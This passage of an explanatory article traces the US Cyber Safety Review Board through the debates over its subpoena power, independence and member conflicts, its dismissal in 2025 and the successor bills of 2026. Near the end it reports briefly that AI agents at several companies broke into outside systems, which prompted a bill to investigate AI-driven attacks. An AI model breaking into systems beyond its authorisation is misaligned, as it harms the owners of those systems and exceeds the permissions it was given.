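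Miller also feared that subpoenas would damage CISA's relations with companies that share information voluntarily. Silvers answered that the board would hardly ever issue them. Miller thought Congress should wait to grant the subpoena power until CISA had finished its incident reporting rule under CIRCIA. Herr disagreed, comparing incident reports to the labels on a set of folders and the board's work to the papers inside. Nearly three years later, companies are still waiting for the CIRCIA rule, which makes Miller's advice look worse than it did at the time.

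Hassan asked what obstacles the board had met without subpoena power, but none of the witnesses named a company that had refused to help. Wheeler said only that the real answers often lay "three layers deeper" than what she believed the board was getting. Silvers conceded at the 2024 event that "so far, we haven't needed to do that", so the argument for subpoenas rested mostly on possible future refusals.

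The best evidence that companies might not cooperate with the board came from Microsoft. At a House hearing on June 13, 2024, its president, Brad Smith, complained that competitors had exploited the board's report, and warned that the next company might not be "as willing as we were to share everything". Asked about this, Silvers said, "We're going to find out," according to Federal News Network. He was hopeful because the board had credibility, and claimed that "no one has ever criticized the underlying substance" of its work. Wheeler and Miller had come close in January, when they complained that the board's advice was obvious, though not that it was wrong. The board never published another review, so Smith's warning was not tested.

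### Independence and full-time staff

Under the DHS bill, the secretary would appoint the members, choose the chair, receive each report first and decide how much of it to release. This is awkward when the department's own conduct is at issue. Miller observed that the board had not investigated SolarWinds, the attack in which hackers breached DHS itself.

Wheeler wanted Congress to fund a separate civilian agency. She said that if the NTSB worked like the CSRB, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta executive would investigate crashes. Herr was more patient, noting that the NTSB had taken about 50 years to reach its present form. He treated the freedom to choose cases as separate from the freedom to investigate them.

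Silvers answered that letting two-thirds of the members start a review would create a "norm of independence" in choosing cases. On a full board of 20, that would take 14 votes, so the ten members from outside the government would still have needed at least four federal members to join them. The bill also left appointments and publication with the secretary.

Wheeler objected that all 15 board members had other jobs, and Herr proposed a core of full-time members. The DHS proposal partly addressed these concerns by providing permanent staff to do the legwork under part-time members. Silvers wanted more resources, but is not known to have asked for full-time members.

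Wheeler also opposed requiring security clearances, arguing that they would shrink an already small pool of experts and that small businesses do not need classified information to fix their systems, but the bill required them. A board without access to classified information would probably have had a harder time reviewing a case like the Microsoft intrusion, where the suspects work for a foreign state.

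### Members with a stake in a review

Members of Miller's organization disagreed about whether company employees should sit on the board. Some valued what security firms see across their customers' networks, and others feared competitors would gain an advantage. Herr thought a board with no possible conflicts of interest would know too little about the technology to be useful. He suggested having substitutes with similar expertise ready to replace board members who had to step aside.

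Silvers also defended having industry members on the board. He said at the 2024 event that government had the tools and authorities, but that the board also needed people who "truly understand how these things play out in the field". The board already had a practice of recusal, which kept Adkins and others out of the Microsoft review, and the bill would have made recusal a legal requirement. Smith still objected to the presence of competitors, which suggests that recusal may prevent a conflict of interest without removing the suspicion of one.

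Representative Garbarino also criticized the board in March 2025. He wrote that the industry was "too intertwined" to clear members who might work for competitors, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairman Garbarino Urges Trump Administration to Examine Cyber Safety Review Board's Efficacy* (2025). He doubted that part-time members could act in a personal capacity and complained that DHS had no clear criteria for selecting them.

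### The end of the board

By then the board had no members. Its last case was Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking campaign that reached at least nine major U.S. telecommunications companies. In late October 2024, the board said it would begin a review "at the appropriate time". Fang (2024) reported in *Senators Ask Cyber Review Board to Conduct Investigation on Chinese Hack Group* that senators from both parties, including Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, wrote to Silvers on November 14, urging him to start immediately. Silvers left DHS five weeks later.

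DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory boards, including the CSRB, in January 2025, in the first days of President Trump's second term (Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). Acting secretary Benjamine Huffman wrote that the aim was to "eliminate a misuse of resources", and DHS told members that they could reapply (TechRadar's *‘You’re fired’*). The CSRB's review of Salt Typhoon stopped midway.

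DHS's bill might have kept the board from being left empty, because it would have legally required the secretary to maintain one. The dismissals could perhaps still have gone ahead, since the bill had no clause limiting the secretary's power to remove members. An executive order gives much weaker protection than a law because a later president can revoke it.

Troy Edgar, the nominee for DHS deputy secretary, told senators in February 2025 that the board would return "at the right time", according to MeriTalk. Garbarino asked DHS to review the board's structure before restoring it. In late May, four Democratic senators, including Slotkin, who had moved to the Senate that year, urged the department to restore the board (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025)). As of November 2026, DHS had announced no new members.

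### New bills in 2026

That month, outages hit Microsoft's email service, air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency within six days. Officials did not blame hackers for any of them. The old board's charter defined a significant incident by the harm done, so it could have covered an accident, but none of the board's three reviews had examined one. Silvers, by then in private practice, told Hanson that it was "critical to examine serious cyber incidents independently", and that AI was making attacks faster and more severe.

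Congress now has two bills that would create a successor to the board. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced one in September 2026 after AI agents at several companies broke into outside systems. His bill, which is close to what Wheeler asked for, would create an independent board with subpoena power and its own technical staff. The Senate would confirm its five members for five-year terms, and no more than three could come from one party. But the board would mainly investigate attacks by AI agents, according to Johnson (2026) in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*. An operation run by human hackers, like Salt Typhoon, might therefore fall outside its scope.

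Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on November 17. It would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, which would probably revive the argument about independence from DHS. Silvers spoke favorably of this bill and said that many in the field hoped the new Congress would take up the subject. Both bills are still in committee and will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.
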